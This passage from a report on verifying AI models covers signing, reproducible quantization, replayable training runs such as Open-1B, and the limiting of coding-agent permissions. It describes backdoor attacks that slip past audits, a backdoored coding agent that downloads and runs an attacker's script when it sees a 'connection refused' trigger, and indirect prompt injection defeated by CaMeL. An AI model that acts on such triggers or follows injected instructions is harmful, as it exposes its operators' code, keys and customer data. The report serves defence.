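One signature covers the whole manifest, so an attacker can't keep the signed weights and slip in a different configuration file.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, runs the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training system first obtains a certificate tied to the identity of a developer or an automated job. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, so there is no long-lived key to steal. The log is meant to stop a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name. An insider who can use the company's identity can still sign a bad model, but the log will record the signature, and the company can notice it if it monitors the log. Publishers may also skip the log and sign with an ordinary company certificate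 or a bare key.

The user has to specify whose signature they expect, because a check that accepts any valid signature does not stop an attacker who signs. Paxton-Fear could have signed her altered model under her own name, and the signature would have been valid.

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls the company the first major model hub to offer signing. Each signed model has a badge on its page, and users can verify the model with free software and NVIDIA's public certificate.

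Many other open models are on Hugging Face and Kaggle. The signing software's developers designed it so that these hubs could build it in, but the integration was only a proposal when version 1.0 came out in April 2025. A hub would check each signature on upload and show the result on the model's page, and users could trust that result or repeat the check. Publishers can already put a signature file next to a model without the hub's help, but then every user has to know about the check and run it.

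### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the model and that nobody has changed it since. This blocks the swap of finished weights that worried Banerjee and Aarne, as long as the user checks the signature.

A valid signature doesn't show that the model is harmless or that the publisher is honest. If a developer trains on poisoned data, the developer signs the backdoor too. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature on upload, on deployment, and whenever someone uses the model to build another. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so if someone tampers with the model between training and signing, NVIDIA signs the altered file. NVIDIA's example of a signed page shows Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A user who verifies that file learns that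 NVIDIA published it, but still has to trust that NVIDIA received the right file from Meta.

### 198 popular repositories

People who run models on their own computers often use a quantized copy instead of the signed file because it is smaller. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and roughly a quarter of that at 4 bits. They usually download the copy from a third party who quantized the model. Quantization changes the weights, so the copy's hash doesn't match any hash in the developer's manifest.

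In principle, anyone could repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often enough information is published to do this. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the file format of the popular program llama.cpp. Two had no weights file. They examined one file from each of the other 198, which came from 61 publishers.

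A repository counted as verifiable if it provided the full-precision weights, the version of the conversion software, any calibration data, and some record of the computing environment in which the conversion ran. None of the 198 repositories provided all four. The weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them if weights from the parent model's page were accepted, and for 111 if the repository itself had to supply the weights. The descriptions of 19 models named the release of llama.cpp. None named the compiler or the type of processor that the publisher had used for the conversion.

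The count is zero partly because GGUF has no field for the environment. Some files can still be rebuilt without that record. Liu and Tsai rebuilt three of the 198 by trying likely environments until the bytes matched. They haven't established that the environment matters for another 44, which are mostly in simpler or unusual formats.

### Why two honest conversions differ

The formats that cause trouble store weights in blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight in it has a small whole-number code, so that

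$$\text{weight} \approx \text{scale} \times \text{code}$$

Some formats also add an offset. With a scale of 0.02 and no offset, a code of 7 stands for 0.14, and the nearest other values the block can store are 0.12 and 0.16. The converter tries various scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest rounding error. It often also uses a calibration file, which records how important each weight was when the model processed sample text, to give the important weights priority.

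The search for the best scale depends on tiny differences in arithmetic. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. If the machine rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, it gets 0.01, but if it does both operations in a single step and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Some compilers combine the operations by default on some processors (floating-point contraction), and others don't. When two scales are almost equally good, this can change which one is chosen and therefore the codes for the whole block.

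Liu and Tsai converted the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an Arm machine and an x86 machine, the two common processor families. Repeated conversions on the same machine always gave the same file, but files in three of the four formats they tried differed between the two machines. With contraction switched off, the files matched in all four formats. The developer of the tool ggufpacker had already reported both the problem and the fix. The fix seems to barely affect quality, since perplexity rose by 0.06%, within the measurement error. In September 2026, the fix had been submitted to llama.cpp but not yet accepted.

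### Rebuilding eight published files

Next, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild real files. They chose four repositories by the publisher bartowski, who discloses the full-precision weights, the calibration file and the release of llama.cpp, which is more than most publishers disclose. They took a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each repository. The table shows the number of tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights) that matched exactly.

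| Model and file | Published description only, x86 | With the two missing settings, x86 | With the two missing settings, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | all | all |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | all | all |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | all | all |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | all | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | all | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | all | all |
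| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | all | all | all |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 at best | 141 of 339 | 141 of 339 |

Only one of the eight files matched when reproduced from the published description alone. The description left out two settings. One is floating-point contraction, which was off by default on x86 but had to be switched off on Arm. The other is the recipe, meaning the precision of each tensor. The label on a "4-bit" file suggests a standard preset, but bartowski had stored some tensors of the Qwen3.5 models more precisely. A verifier can read the recipe from the published file's header. With both settings, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on Arm. Two of the other Arm files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros, which doesn't affect the model.

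The eighth file came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts itself to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six environments without finding the right one.

They also failed to reproduce a calibration file from the same sample text. None of the 186 entries matched exactly. They typically differed by about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model. Publishers therefore have to supply the calibration file itself.

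These rebuilds start from the publisher's full-precision GGUF file, which was itself converted from the file the developer released. For one other model, Liu and Tsai also repeated that earlier conversion and got the same bytes, so verifying every step back to the developer's file looks feasible.

### Signing the copy, or accepting a near match

If the publisher of a quantized model signs it, users know who made the copy, but not whether it is a faithful conversion of the original. A dishonest converter can add a backdoor during conversion and sign the result. The converter and the developer are usually different parties with different keys, so no signature connects the two files, and users can confirm that one came from the other only by repeating the conversion.

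Liu and Tsai also tested whether a verifier who can't reproduce the environment could accept any copy close enough to their own rebuild. Differences between honest builds were mostly tiny, and changing a code by one step typically moved a weight about 20 times as far. Enough random tampering is therefore easy to spot. But a verifier who doesn't know the environment must tolerate the largest differences between honest builds, and in a model of 1.5 billion parameters this allowed about 2 million edits.

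An attacker can alter a model's answers by making small changes to the stored numbers for a single word. Liu and Tsai did this to make a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the changes didn't show up in any of their statistics. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, so it isn't reliable yet, but it shows that a copy can't be trusted just because its numbers are close to those in the signed file.

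Checking a random sample of the file has a similar weakness. If an attacker has altered $m$ of a file's $N$ blocks and the verifier rebuilds $k$ of them, the chance of catching the attacker is at least

$$1 - e^{-km/N}.$$

A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are bad, the verifier has to rebuild about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file, to have a 95% chance of detecting a bad one. If only one is bad, the verifier has to rebuild 95% of the file for the same chance, and might as well rebuild all of it.

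### Attacks that pass an exact rebuild

An exact rebuild reveals any change that the converter made to the weights, down to a single bit. It reveals nothing about what the converter started with. In an attack called Mind the Gap, which Egashira and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker prepares full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them. The conversion is honest, so the rebuild matches and the backdoor is in both copies. (Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a small model and didn't get a working attack, so it may take some skill.)

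The converter also supplies the calibration file, and could choose one that pushes the rounding in a harmful direction. A verifier who repeats the conversion with the same file will get the same harmful result. Other researchers have built backdoors without changing the weights by editing the chat template, the text in the GGUF file that wraps every message before the model reads it. A signed manifest would record which calibration file and template the converter used, but somebody would still have to inspect them.

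### What Debian did

Ordinary software used to have the same problem. A user could read a program's source code but could not tell whether the compiled version came from it. Liu and Tsai cite Debian, a volunteer-run operating system that has worked on this for a decade. In one release, more than 96% of packages come out identical when the project's tests build them twice in deliberately different environments.

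Debian's figure measures whether rebuilding works, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0 of 198 for models, which measures whether publishers record enough to try. It might be fairer to compare it with the seven files out of eight, though these came from one unusually open publisher.

Debian's task was also easier because many of the differences between its builds were timestamps and folder names, which a tool can strip out. In quantized models, the differences are in the weights, so publishers must either record the environment or switch off whatever depends on it. Liu and Tsai propose doing both. The converter would sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion, volunteers would repeat the conversion and post signed results in a public log, and ordinary users would only consult the log. If only one output is correct, one honest volunteer is enough to expose a bad file.

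### Bills of materials and admission gates

All of this protects only people who check, and most won't do so by hand. An organisation can automate the check with an admission gate, a program that inspects every model before allowing it into the organisation's systems.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate of this kind. It relies on attestations, which are signed, machine-verifiable statements about how a file was made. Some would cover the datasets, code, software versions, random seeds and hardware used in training. Others would cover details of the release, such as the file format, malware scan results and the permissions the model needs. The publisher would supply the release statements as an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list modelled on the ingredient lists that software companies already use. Each statement includes the model's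 hash, so nobody can attach it to a different file.

The gate checks the signatures, scans the files, and allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine. If a team downloaded an unsigned model in a format that can run code while loading, the gate would quarantine it and list what is missing. Approved models would still run with restricted network and file access.

Tan and colleagues haven't tested the gate. They plan to try it on a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face and backdoored models, and to measure delays and false alarms. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. This could make the gate look better than it is, since a rule can fire without stopping the attack. Most of the checks address malicious code rather than malicious weights. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static scans can't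 fully detect backdoors. A backdoored model with complete and truthful paperwork would presumably pass.

Liu and Tsai looked at the main specifications for signing, attestation and bills of materials. None of them requires the publisher of a quantized model to tie the calibration file to the model made with it, or to describe the conversion environment well enough for someone else to recreate it. A converter could meet every requirement and still leave outsiders unable to check the conversion.

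### The price

How much the gate disrupts users depends mostly on how strict it is. It would block all 198 repositories if it required a full record for rebuilding the model file. If it required only weights and calibration data that anyone can obtain, it would block 50, or 87 if the repository itself had to supply the weights. Nearly all of the blocked models are probably harmless, and users who need one will look for a way around the gate.

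Publishers only have to change a compiler setting, add a few lines of description and upload some large files. A verifier has to download the full-precision weights and repeat the conversion, which Liu and Tsai could do for models of up to 14 billion parameters on one Apple computer and one workstation. An organisation with that much capacity could more simply download the signed original and quantize the model itself, so that it doesn't have to trust a converter. This is probably the best choice for a company that uses a handful of models, but it's less attractive for hobbyists, or for models so large that storing the original is a burden.

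Strict gates also favour a few well-organised publishers. Of the 19 descriptions that named a release of llama.cpp, 18 came from two publishers. If everyone relies on the same few publishers, an insider at one of them, or someone who steals its key, can get a backdoored file to many users. The public log should help the publisher notice a forged release, but perhaps only after people have installed it.

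Everyone in this chain also depends on the developer of the original model. Semgrep wants developers to let independent auditors examine the data, the filtering and the training. As flyingpenguin notes, outsiders can also repeat the training themselves, but only if the developer has published the data as well as the weights.

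## Open-1B: a training run that outsiders can replay

Even when a developer publishes its data, an outsider who repeats the training normally gets slightly different weights because of rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

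Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of threads, and different GPU models split it differently, which can change the result slightly. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so these differences grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, and the weights still diverged. Deterministic settings make a run repeatable only on one type of machine.

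This helps a dishonest trainer hide tampering. Suppose a company secretly adds 250 poisoned documents to the declared data. An auditor who repeats the declared run gets different weights, but that would happen even if the company were honest. The auditor therefore has to accept any result within some margin, and an attacker whose changes stay within that margin passes the audit.

### Two earlier attempts

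*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the Proof-of-Training-Data. The trainer hands over a transcript of the run, made up of the data, the code and regularly saved checkpoints, and the auditor runs tests that need little computation to see whether the transcript is genuine. The main test works because a language model briefly fits text it has just seen better than other text. If the transcript lists certain documents just before the tenth checkpoint, the model's error on them should drop at that checkpoint. Testing 1% of the documents this way takes about 1.3% of the computation used in training. In experiments with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the tests exposed checkpoints that nobody had trained and transcripts that combined two different runs.

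They can't expose documents that the trainer left out of the transcript, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. A large addition moves the weights unusually far, and the auditor can then retrain that segment. But the smaller of the two additions that Choi and colleagues tried was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 tokens in the poisoning experiment's 250 documents. Choi and colleagues say that the method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors.

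Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the margin. The trainer computes at 64-bit precision and rounds every intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. Occasionally a result is so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer therefore logs its rounding choices, and the auditor copies them in these borderline cases. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of these corrections per step, but nobody can predict which results will need them, so the log took up about 20 MB per step for GPT-2.

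With the corrections, an honest auditor gets exactly the trainer's weights. Both sides hash their checkpoints, and if the hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where they do. For 1,000 checkpoints, that takes about ten comparisons. The method catches anything that changes the weights, even one extra document. It worked between all three GPU types on models of up to 117 million parameters, and made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. However, the auditor has to repeat the whole run, which takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training. The method also doesn't yet cover training spread over many GPUs, which is how all large models are trained.

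### How Open-1B fixes the order of everything

The company Gensyn is building a network of GPUs whose owners have no particular reason to trust one another, so it needs a way to check that a stranger's machine did the training its owner claims it did. In September 2026, it released a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, which Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open-1B*. Training on 400 billion tokens took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days on 48 H100 GPUs. Gensyn also published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step, and a program for replaying steps.

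The run is meant to be bitwise reproducible, even on different hardware. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, performs every sum in one fixed order and switches off the floating-point contraction that made quantized copies differ. Hardware also differs in how it handles numbers extremely close to zero. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. RepOps replaces them with zero on all hardware, following the general rule of matching the least capable machine.

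The GPUs also have to combine their work in a fixed order. Each one computes how the weights should change to fit its share of the text, and the cluster adds up the results. The order of addition normally depends on the cluster's layout. For Open-1B, the eight GPUs in each machine add their results in numerical order. The six machines then combine theirs in pairs, then pairs of pairs. A single computer can later add the results in the same order.

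Then there is the data. Changing the number of GPUs usually changes which text the model sees at which step. Donaghy and colleagues instead cut the corpus into one numbered sequence of windows, each 4,097 tokens long. If $R$ GPUs are training, GPU number $r$ takes window $m$ whenever

$$m \bmod R = r.$$

Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU loads each window, but each step still contains the same windows in the same order.

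Random numbers normally depend on the make of the chip and on how it divides its work. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every machine gets the same number. The seed for the whole run was 42. Computing the numbers this way seems to close most of the loophole that Goldwasser and colleagues found in verified training, where a dishonest trainer follows the training procedure but picks the random numbers. A trainer could no longer choose the numbers individually, but could still try many seeds and keep a convenient one.

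To check a step, an auditor loads the last checkpoint before it and replays any steps in between. The auditor's computer then does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, adds up the results in the prescribed order, updates the weights, and compares the hash with the published one. The auditor can use a PC, an Apple computer or a machine with a consumer NVIDIA card.

There is some evidence that this works. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and each restart repeated some steps from the last checkpoint, which let the team compare hashes. But the repeated steps ran on Gensyn's own cluster, and the paper doesn't report an audit by outsiders.

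Gensyn is also evaluating its own product, the RepOps library, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary. If RepOps tampered with the weights, a replay that used it would presumably tamper with them in the same way, and the hashes would match. Replaying the run with an independent implementation of the same arithmetic would rule this out.

### What exact repetition costs

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with a well-optimised version of the same training in PyTorch, the standard software. These are the speeds on 48 GPUs:

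| Software | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | none |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 129,100 | 8.8 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit, no hashes | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit, a hash every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

The paper's headline figure is a slowdown of about five times, but this compares 8-bit training with 16-bit training and leaves out the time spent hashing. At equal precision, the slowdown is almost nine times. The cluster's slow network also slowed PyTorch. On a single machine with eight GPUs, where the network doesn't matter, RepOps was 6.8 times slower at 8 bits and 12.2 times slower at 16. Hashing adds about 6 seconds to every step, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of that by moving the work onto the GPU.

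Training on the 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days at PyTorch's speed. Gensyn blames the overhead and its limited resources for the small amount of training data, a tenth of what the comparable model OLMo 2 1B received. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on the benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2. The 8-bit arithmetic probably hurt performance as well. By the end of training, the model's loss differed from the 16-bit PyTorch version's by about 0.2 nats, or roughly 22% in perplexity.

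The paper doesn't include a replay time for ordinary hardware, but its speed measurements allow a rough estimate. One H100 running RepOps handles about 5,300 tokens per second, and most steps contain 4.7 million tokens, so replaying one step takes about 15 minutes. Replaying the whole run would take about 880 days on one H100 and longer, perhaps much longer, on a home computer.

### How many steps someone has to replay

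If an attacker tampered with $m$ of the $N$ steps and auditors replay $k$ steps at random, the chance that they miss all the bad ones is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^k.$$

Suppose the attacker altered 810 of the 80,957 steps, or 1%. Replaying 300 random steps gives

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

so the auditors have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the attacker altered a single step, even 1,000 replays would miss it 98.8% of the time.

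One step may be enough for a backdoor. Whoever runs the training can secretly fine-tune a copy of the model and report the jump from the honest weights to the backdoored ones as an ordinary step. Every other step would then replay perfectly. Auditors can start with the steps where the weights moved unusually far, as Choi and colleagues suggest. The attacker could split the jump into many smaller ones to hide it better, but then auditors who check steps at random would be more likely to find a bad one.

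Sampling also takes more compute than the formula suggests. The checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor who picks a step at random has to replay about 50 steps on average to check it. The 300 random checks above could require replaying about 15,000 steps, which would take five months on one H100.

It makes more sense to replay every interval between consecutive checkpoints in full. Open-1B has 810 intervals, and most would take an H100 about a day each. Donaghy and colleagues want volunteers to divide up the work, much as programmers each review part of an open-source project. Somebody should assign the intervals, though, because volunteers picking at random would need about 5,900 picks on average to cover all 810.

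Once auditors have replayed every interval and found that each one starts from exactly the state in which the previous one ended, the run cannot contain even a single bad step. This requires honest auditors, since anyone can report a match without replaying anything. Several people should therefore check each interval, and only one of them needs to be honest. A false alarm is less of a problem because others can repeat the replay.

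### Faithful training on poisoned data

A complete audit would show that Open-1B is the product of its declared data and recipe, but not that the data is clean. The corpus contains 332 million documents from four public collections, and two thirds of the tokens come from a single collection of web pages. Donaghy and colleagues relied on the filters that the collections' makers had already applied. They added three of their own, which removed educational pages with low scores, code files that were too large or had the wrong licence, and empty documents, but did not check for poison.

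If some of those documents were poisoned, every replay would reproduce any resulting backdoor and the hashes would still match. Donaghy and colleagues say that replay can expose backdoors that come from undisclosed data, and they don't claim that it would expose this kind.

Published data and exact replay would still help after someone became suspicious. Researchers could look up the step at which the model saw a suspect document, then retrain from an earlier checkpoint without it. Any change in the weights would be due to the missing document, not the hardware. This experiment could have settled whether Pliny the Liberator's text caused the DeepSeek R1 jailbreak. It might be expensive, since researchers would have to repeat all the training after that step.

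The audit also covers only the pre-trained model. Auditing later steps, such as turning it into an assistant or quantizing it, would require further records. A signature on the finished weights shows who published them but not how they were produced.

### Checking a run without publishing the data

The leading AI companies keep their training data private, and few would accept a fivefold slowdown. Several methods might give outsiders some assurance while the data stays private, but each requires them to trust something else.

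A zero-knowledge proof requires the least trust. The trainer proves mathematically that it followed the declared procedure, without revealing the data or the weights. But these proofs are slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes for one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Their own method took 6 seconds on the same kind of task, including the audit. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that a later system takes less than a second per update at 10 million parameters. Open-1B is 160 times larger, and each of its training steps covers millions of tokens. Liu and Sharma also cite a 2026 preprint by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible*, so not everyone thinks the proofs are too slow for large models.

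Secure hardware is a more practical option. The chip shields the computation from the machine's owner and signs an attestation of what it ran. Srivastava and colleagues say this slows training but don't give a figure. They also warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU can destroy the guarantee. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) add in *OVIG* that the chips can leak information through side channels such as timing.

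In Liu and Sharma's own method, a program runs beside the training and writes a signed record of every update, which they call a witness. The record contains hashes of the data and a short fingerprint of the weights, so nobody can swap the weights between two updates without detection. The program also replays a random 1% of the updates. An outsider can check the record without learning how the company trains its models. For a model of 2.02 billion parameters, the method made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use 1.11 times as much memory. This is far less overhead than Open-1B's method adds.

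The price is weaker assurance. If an attacker spreads 250 undeclared documents over 250 updates, the chance that the program replays at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 92\%.$$

If the attacker puts them all into one update, the chance is 1%. The experiments showed near-certain rejection at the amounts of poison that matter in practice, but with the tampering spread evenly over the run. The program also runs on the trainer's own machine. In the fast version, Liu and Sharma obscure the code of the part that signs the record and assume that the trainer can't forge its output, which is a strong assumption when the attacker controls the machine.

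A developer might instead show the data to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system of this kind for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider seals a record of every step, along with regular checkpoints, before the auditor chooses which steps to replay, so the provider can't change the record to suit the auditor's choice. Training models of 7 billion parameters took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of the extra time came from making the arithmetic repeatable, and the sealing added less than 1%.

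That is much less than Open-1B's overhead because the auditor has to use the same type of GPU and the same software. In a 100-step test, the researchers falsified two records and skipped one update. A random audit of ten steps caught one of the false records, in which the weights were listed as unchanged when they had changed. If an auditor samples ten of 200 steps and ten of the 200 are bad, the chance of picking at least one bad step is 41%. If only one is bad, the chance falls to 5%.

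Xia and colleagues tried to improve on this by sampling more often from steps with unusual records. When the cheater had changed learning rates, this cut audit time by 49% or 67%. When the cheater had skipped updates, which looked normal, the audit took 38% longer than with plain random sampling. The researchers calculated the audit sizes for these comparisons using the location of the cheating, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A few poisoned documents in a large batch might well look normal too.

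OVIG goes back to accepting a margin, but a narrower one. Su and colleagues measure how much gradients (the direction and size of each change to the weights) differ between honest GPUs, and reject anything beyond that. This added 14.3% to the computation, and the check caught every attack they tried, including one designed around the rule to stay inside the margin. Still, they don't aim to catch every deviation, and an attacker can always make changes small enough to fit within a margin.

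### Protecting the run from insiders

All these methods are meant to convince outsiders. A company that trusts its management but worries about a rogue employee or a hacker can use simpler measures. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes for spotting insider threats. For example, a company could require a second engineer to approve every change to the training code, and store the log where the training team can't edit it. An attacker would then need an accomplice or a second stolen account, and would leave a trace.

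Stored checkpoints let the company's security team replay suspicious parts of the run later. The team has the original hardware, so it can avoid the overhead of making different kinds of chip produce the same results, as Open-1B does. Its overhead should be closer to the 13% to 50% that Xia and colleagues measured, although they only fine-tuned models and a large pre-training run may differ.

Storage is manageable for small models. Open-1B keeps 2 bytes for each weight and 8 for the optimizer's running averages, so a checkpoint takes about 16 GB and all 810 take 13 TB. At the same rate, one checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters would take 10 TB. A company would probably keep fewer checkpoints of such a model, which would make each replay longer.

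Banerjee and Aarne don't estimate the cost of access controls and logs, but most of it is presumably staff time and slower work. These measures give outsiders very little assurance, since the company controls both the log and the people who read it. If the company's leaders wanted to give the model a secret loyalty, they could approve the change themselves.

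## A backdoored coding agent with limited permissions

A company that uses someone else's model can't control how the developer trained it, but it can limit what the model can access. This matters most for agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can act as well as answer. A coding agent, for example, writes commands, and a program called a harness runs them and shows the model the output.

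Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, demonstrated in 2026 what a backdoor in such an agent can do. His attack, Lazarus, alters a model's weights after training. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model made for terminal work. He asked the altered model to fix a web server, and it worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a command to download and run an external script.

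The error message was the trigger. Servers often return it, usually because a program isn't running, so an attacker who chose it would only have to wait for one to occur.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the altered Nemotron model generated text freely, it wrote the planted command in about 99% of runs that contained the trigger. This held whether the trigger was in the user's request or appeared later, in a tool's output or the model's own text. In 4,273 runs without a trigger, the command appeared about three times. The command was harmless and only printed a short message.

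Ordinary use would give little warning. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks before the alteration and 37 after it. Each task was tried only once, so the difference could be chance.

Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the weights but not the harness, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the machine the agent works on. This makes permissions useful, because the backdoor determines which command the model writes, but the company's software determines whether that command runs and what it can reach. A short command can fetch a script of any length, so the agent's access limits the damage and the size of the backdoor hardly matters. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Papailiopoulos says the agent runs the attacker's code "with whatever access you gave it".

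### Following the command

The published account of the demonstration stops at the script. A real attack would probably continue:

1. The model writes the command, and the harness runs it.
2. The machine contacts the attacker's server and downloads the script.
3. The script reads files and looks for keys.
4. It sends what it finds to the attacker, or uses the keys on other systems.
5. It installs something that lets the attacker return.

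The harness could ask a person for approval before the first step. A refusal would stop the attack, but the person may well approve, because developers often install legitimate tools with a command that looks just like this one, and downloading something is a plausible way to fix a broken server.

A list of permitted network destinations can block the download without relying on anyone's judgement. If the machine can reach only the company's code server and an internal store of approved software packages, the download fails because the attacker's server isn't on the list. The failed attempt also gives the company a warning, since a coding agent has no obvious reason to contact an unknown address in the middle of a repair. The list has to be narrow, because if it includes a public site where anyone can open an account, the attacker can put the script there and have the stolen files uploaded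 to the same place. Software outside the agent's machine should enforce the list, so that a script that does get through can't switch it off.

If the script does run, it can read and change anything the agent can, including source code and the keys to cloud services, as Zeng and colleagues point out. The company can restrict this access by giving the agent a copy of the one project it is working on and keeping everything else off the machine. The restriction has to apply to all of the agent's tools. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a weakness in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs a coding agent inside automated software builds. One of the agent's tools was in a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs), but another could still read an API key.

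The agent usually needs some credentials to do its work. If they expire after an hour, an attacker who gets them the next day can't use them. But a script can use them within seconds, so limiting what they allow matters more. A key that can only propose changes to one project can't open the customer database. The company can also keep the key on a separate machine that adds it to approved requests as they pass through. The script then can't steal the key, although it can still make approved kinds of requests.

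To deal with the last step, the company creates a fresh virtual machine for each task and deletes it afterwards, together with anything the script installed. Microsoft (2026) similarly recommends running OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with its own low-privilege credentials, no sensitive data, and a plan for rebuilding. Deleting the machine doesn't bring back stolen data or undo changes on other systems.

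Programs sometimes escape from virtual machines, so the security company LevelBlue recommends least privilege for backdoored language models instead of a sandbox alone. Several AI laboratories had isolation failures in 2026. If the machine contains little worth stealing and has few useful connections, an escape is less useful to the attacker, though it may still give them a route to neighbouring systems.

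### The same script with broad and narrow access

In a hypothetical company, one agent works on a developer's laptop under the developer's own account. It can read 40 projects, 25 keys and a database of 200,000 customers, and can log in to 12 servers. A second agent works on a disposable machine with one project and one key, which it can use only to propose changes to that project. The same script runs on both machines. The costs below are invented, but they show where the savings come from.

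| Damage | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen source code, at $10,000 per project | $400,000 | $10,000 |
| Keys to replace and investigate, at $2,000 each | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Exposed customer records, at $5 each | $1,000,000 | none |
| Machines to rebuild, at $4,000 each | $52,000 | none |
| **Total** | **$1,502,000** | **$12,000** |

In this calculation, narrow access reduces the damage by a factor of about 125 even though the script gets past the network list. If the list blocks the script nine times out of ten, the average damage per activation falls to $1,200.

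Most of the reduction in potential damage comes from removing access to the customer database, which the agent never needed. A company that can't manage a full set of restrictions should probably start by removing unneeded access like this, because the agent can still do all its tasks. The reduction is smaller when the work requires sensitive data. An agent that repairs the customer database needs access to it, so the company has to decide what the agent may do with each record.

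### CaMeL

An agent with ordinary permission to send email can usually send any file to anybody. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which instead checks whether each action is allowed for the data involved.

CaMeL is designed to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The agent may mistake these instructions for the user's and follow them. CaMeL separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads outside data.

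Suppose a user writes, "Send the March invoice to the address in Ana's last email." The planning model sees this request and a list of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program:

```
mail    = get_last_email(sender="Ana")
address = ask_reader("Which address does she give?", mail)
invoice = get_file("March invoice")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

A second model, the reader, receives the email and extracts the address. It has no tools and must answer in a preset format, here an email address. If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the reader may be fooled but cannot delete anything. It can still return the wrong address.

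An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. The address is labeled as coming from Ana's email. The invoice is labeled with a list of permitted readers, taken from the file's sharing settings.

The labels follow the data through every calculation. If the program combines $x$ and $y$ into $z$, then

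$$\text{sources}(z) = \text{sources}(x) \cup \text{sources}(y),$$

$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y).$$

If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Rewriting the text doesn't remove a label, so an attacker can't get around the rule by having a secret translated or paraphrased.

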